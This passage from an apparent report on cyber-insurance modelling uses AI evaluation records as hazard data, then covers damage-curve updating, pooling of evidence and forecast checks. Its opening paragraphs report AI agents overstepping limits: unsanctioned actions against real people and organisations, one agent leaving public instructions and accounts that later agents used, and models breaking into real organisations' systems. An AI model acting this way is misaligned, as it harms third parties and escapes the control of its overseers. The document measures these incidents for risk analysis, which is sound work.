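AISI's July 2026 tests, in which agents acted against real people and organisations, provide an AI record with a denominator. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 4% to 15%. The breakdown by model implies large differences:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
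|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0%, upper bound 7% |

One agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used, so the runs were not fully independent and the real uncertainty is wider than the interval.

These figures are a rate of events and belong in the hazard module. The denominator is the number of runs, whereas a damage ratio would need the number of people or firms that the agents targeted, the number harmed and their losses. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, so a damage curve fitted to these data would show zero damage. That would be misleading, because AISI reports that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. The rate is also specific to the set-up. The agents had open internet access and no cyber classifiers, and in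 a number of runs a faulty prompt led them to believe that no legitimate solution existed.

A second record shows how much the choice of denominator matters. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models broke into real organisations' systems in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. That is 0.004%, about 1,900 times lower than AISI's share. Anthropic counted every run in which a model could have got online, while AISI counted attempts at one difficult challenge with the internet open. Anthropic later scanned 481 million transcripts and raised its count from three incidents to four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate about 2,600 times lower than three in 141,006 runs.

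One of Anthropic's incidents comes closer to providing the data needed to fit a damage curve, because both the number of targets attacked and the number harmed are known. A model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and compromised one, or about 0.01%. That rate applies only to a quick scan for basic weaknesses, which is a very weak attempt.

### Losses that jump

Even a complete record goes out of date. CyberCube's *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss ratio of US cyber insurers (claims divided by premiums) rose by an average of 30 percentage points in 2019, after the discovery of BlueKeep, a Windows flaw, and the spread of ransomware that criminals could rent. Insurers as a group recognised the scale of the change only when the 2019 accounts came out in early 2020.

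CyberCube's models now allow for such jumps. They give a 25% chance that the loss ratio will be 10 points above plan in a given year, a 10% chance of 20 points, and a low single-digit percentage chance of 30 points. Its catastrophe model also has a "High" frequency setting, for periods when attacks become easier or attackers become less inhibited. After Claude Mythos Preview was announced, CyberCube wrote that both conditions might now hold. As described, the setting raises the number of events. If better AI also makes each event more damaging, the modeller would have to change the damage curve too.

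There are three main ways to allow for change in the damage curve itself. Suppose that two years ago attackers' AI could complete 2-hour tasks, and attempts harmed 8 of the 200 firms they struck. Last year it could complete 16-hour tasks, and attempts harmed 10 of 100. Suppose also that next year it will be able to complete 128-hour tasks.

| Method | Forecast share harmed next year |
|---|---|
| Pool all records equally | 6% |
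| Halve the weight of the older year | 7% |
| Rescale by intensity, with a logistic curve through both years | 23% |
| Keep last year's 10%, with the weight of only ten firms | 10%, with a range from 0.3% to 34% |

Discounting old data can't forecast a value higher than any in the record, so it always lags while attacks are getting stronger. Rescaling can, but it assumes that the curve holds at an intensity nobody has seen and that firms' defences stay the same. A wide prior gives an imprecise forecast, which is a poor basis for a price, but new data correct it quickly. If attempts harm five of the first 20 firms struck next year, the estimate from the wide prior moves to 20%, while the estimate from the pooled record moves only to 7%. The best compromise is probably to centre the forecast on the rescaled value and keep a wide range around it. Trout and colleagues likewise expect models based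 on past losses to lag behind AI, and suggest that insurers also use current test results in setting prices.

### Combining experts, trials and records

The logistic curve has a slope $b$, which sets how fast the odds of harm rise with the AI's task length. Each kind of evidence can supply an estimate of it. In an invented case, an expert panel suggests 0.50. A trial finds that moving from a 2-hour to a 16-hour model doubles the odds of success, which gives $\ln 2/\ln 8 = 0.33$. The two years of records give 0.47. The modeller weights each estimate by one over its squared standard error:

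| Evidence | Slope $b$ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Uplift trial | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Records | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Combined | 0.42 | 0.13 |

Last year, attempts harmed 10% of the firms they struck. Applying the combined slope to that figure gives a forecast of 21% for next year, with a range of 14% to 31% from uncertainty in the slope alone.

The trial deserves less weight than its standard error alone would give it, because laboratory volunteers may behave differently from criminals attacking a defended firm. Doubling its standard error moves the slope only to 0.46, so discounting the trial this way has little effect on the forecast. A more serious risk is that the estimates aren't independent. Experts who have read about the trial and the incidents will repeat some of that evidence, making the combined standard error too small.

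### How a wrong curve would reveal itself

The most direct way to check a curve is to publish its forecast before the year begins and count the harmed firms afterwards. If the curve predicts harm at 21% of struck firms and attackers strike 100, about 21 should suffer harm, and chance alone would rarely take the count below 13 or above 29. A count of 45 would be too high even for a true share of 31%, so the curve itself would be wrong. This check works for common events. If the curve predicts 10% and the true share is 20%, about 70 struck firms are enough to detect the difference, provided that someone also counts the unharmed ones.

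Checking only the total loss can miss large errors, because many small losses and a few large ones can have the same total but cost an insurer very different amounts. The modeller has to check the event rate, the share of firms harmed and the loss per harmed firm separately. If errors grow as attackers use more recently released models, that would suggest the intensity measure is no longer sufficient.

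The tail is almost impossible to check this way because a decade without extreme events is weak evidence for one low rate over another. Forecasts of epidemics have the same problem. Near misses are more useful because they happen more often. CyberCube counted over 100 potential catastrophes in six years, or about 17 a year. If a model predicts 17 in a year and 40 occur, the modeller will know within that year that the predicted rate is wrong.
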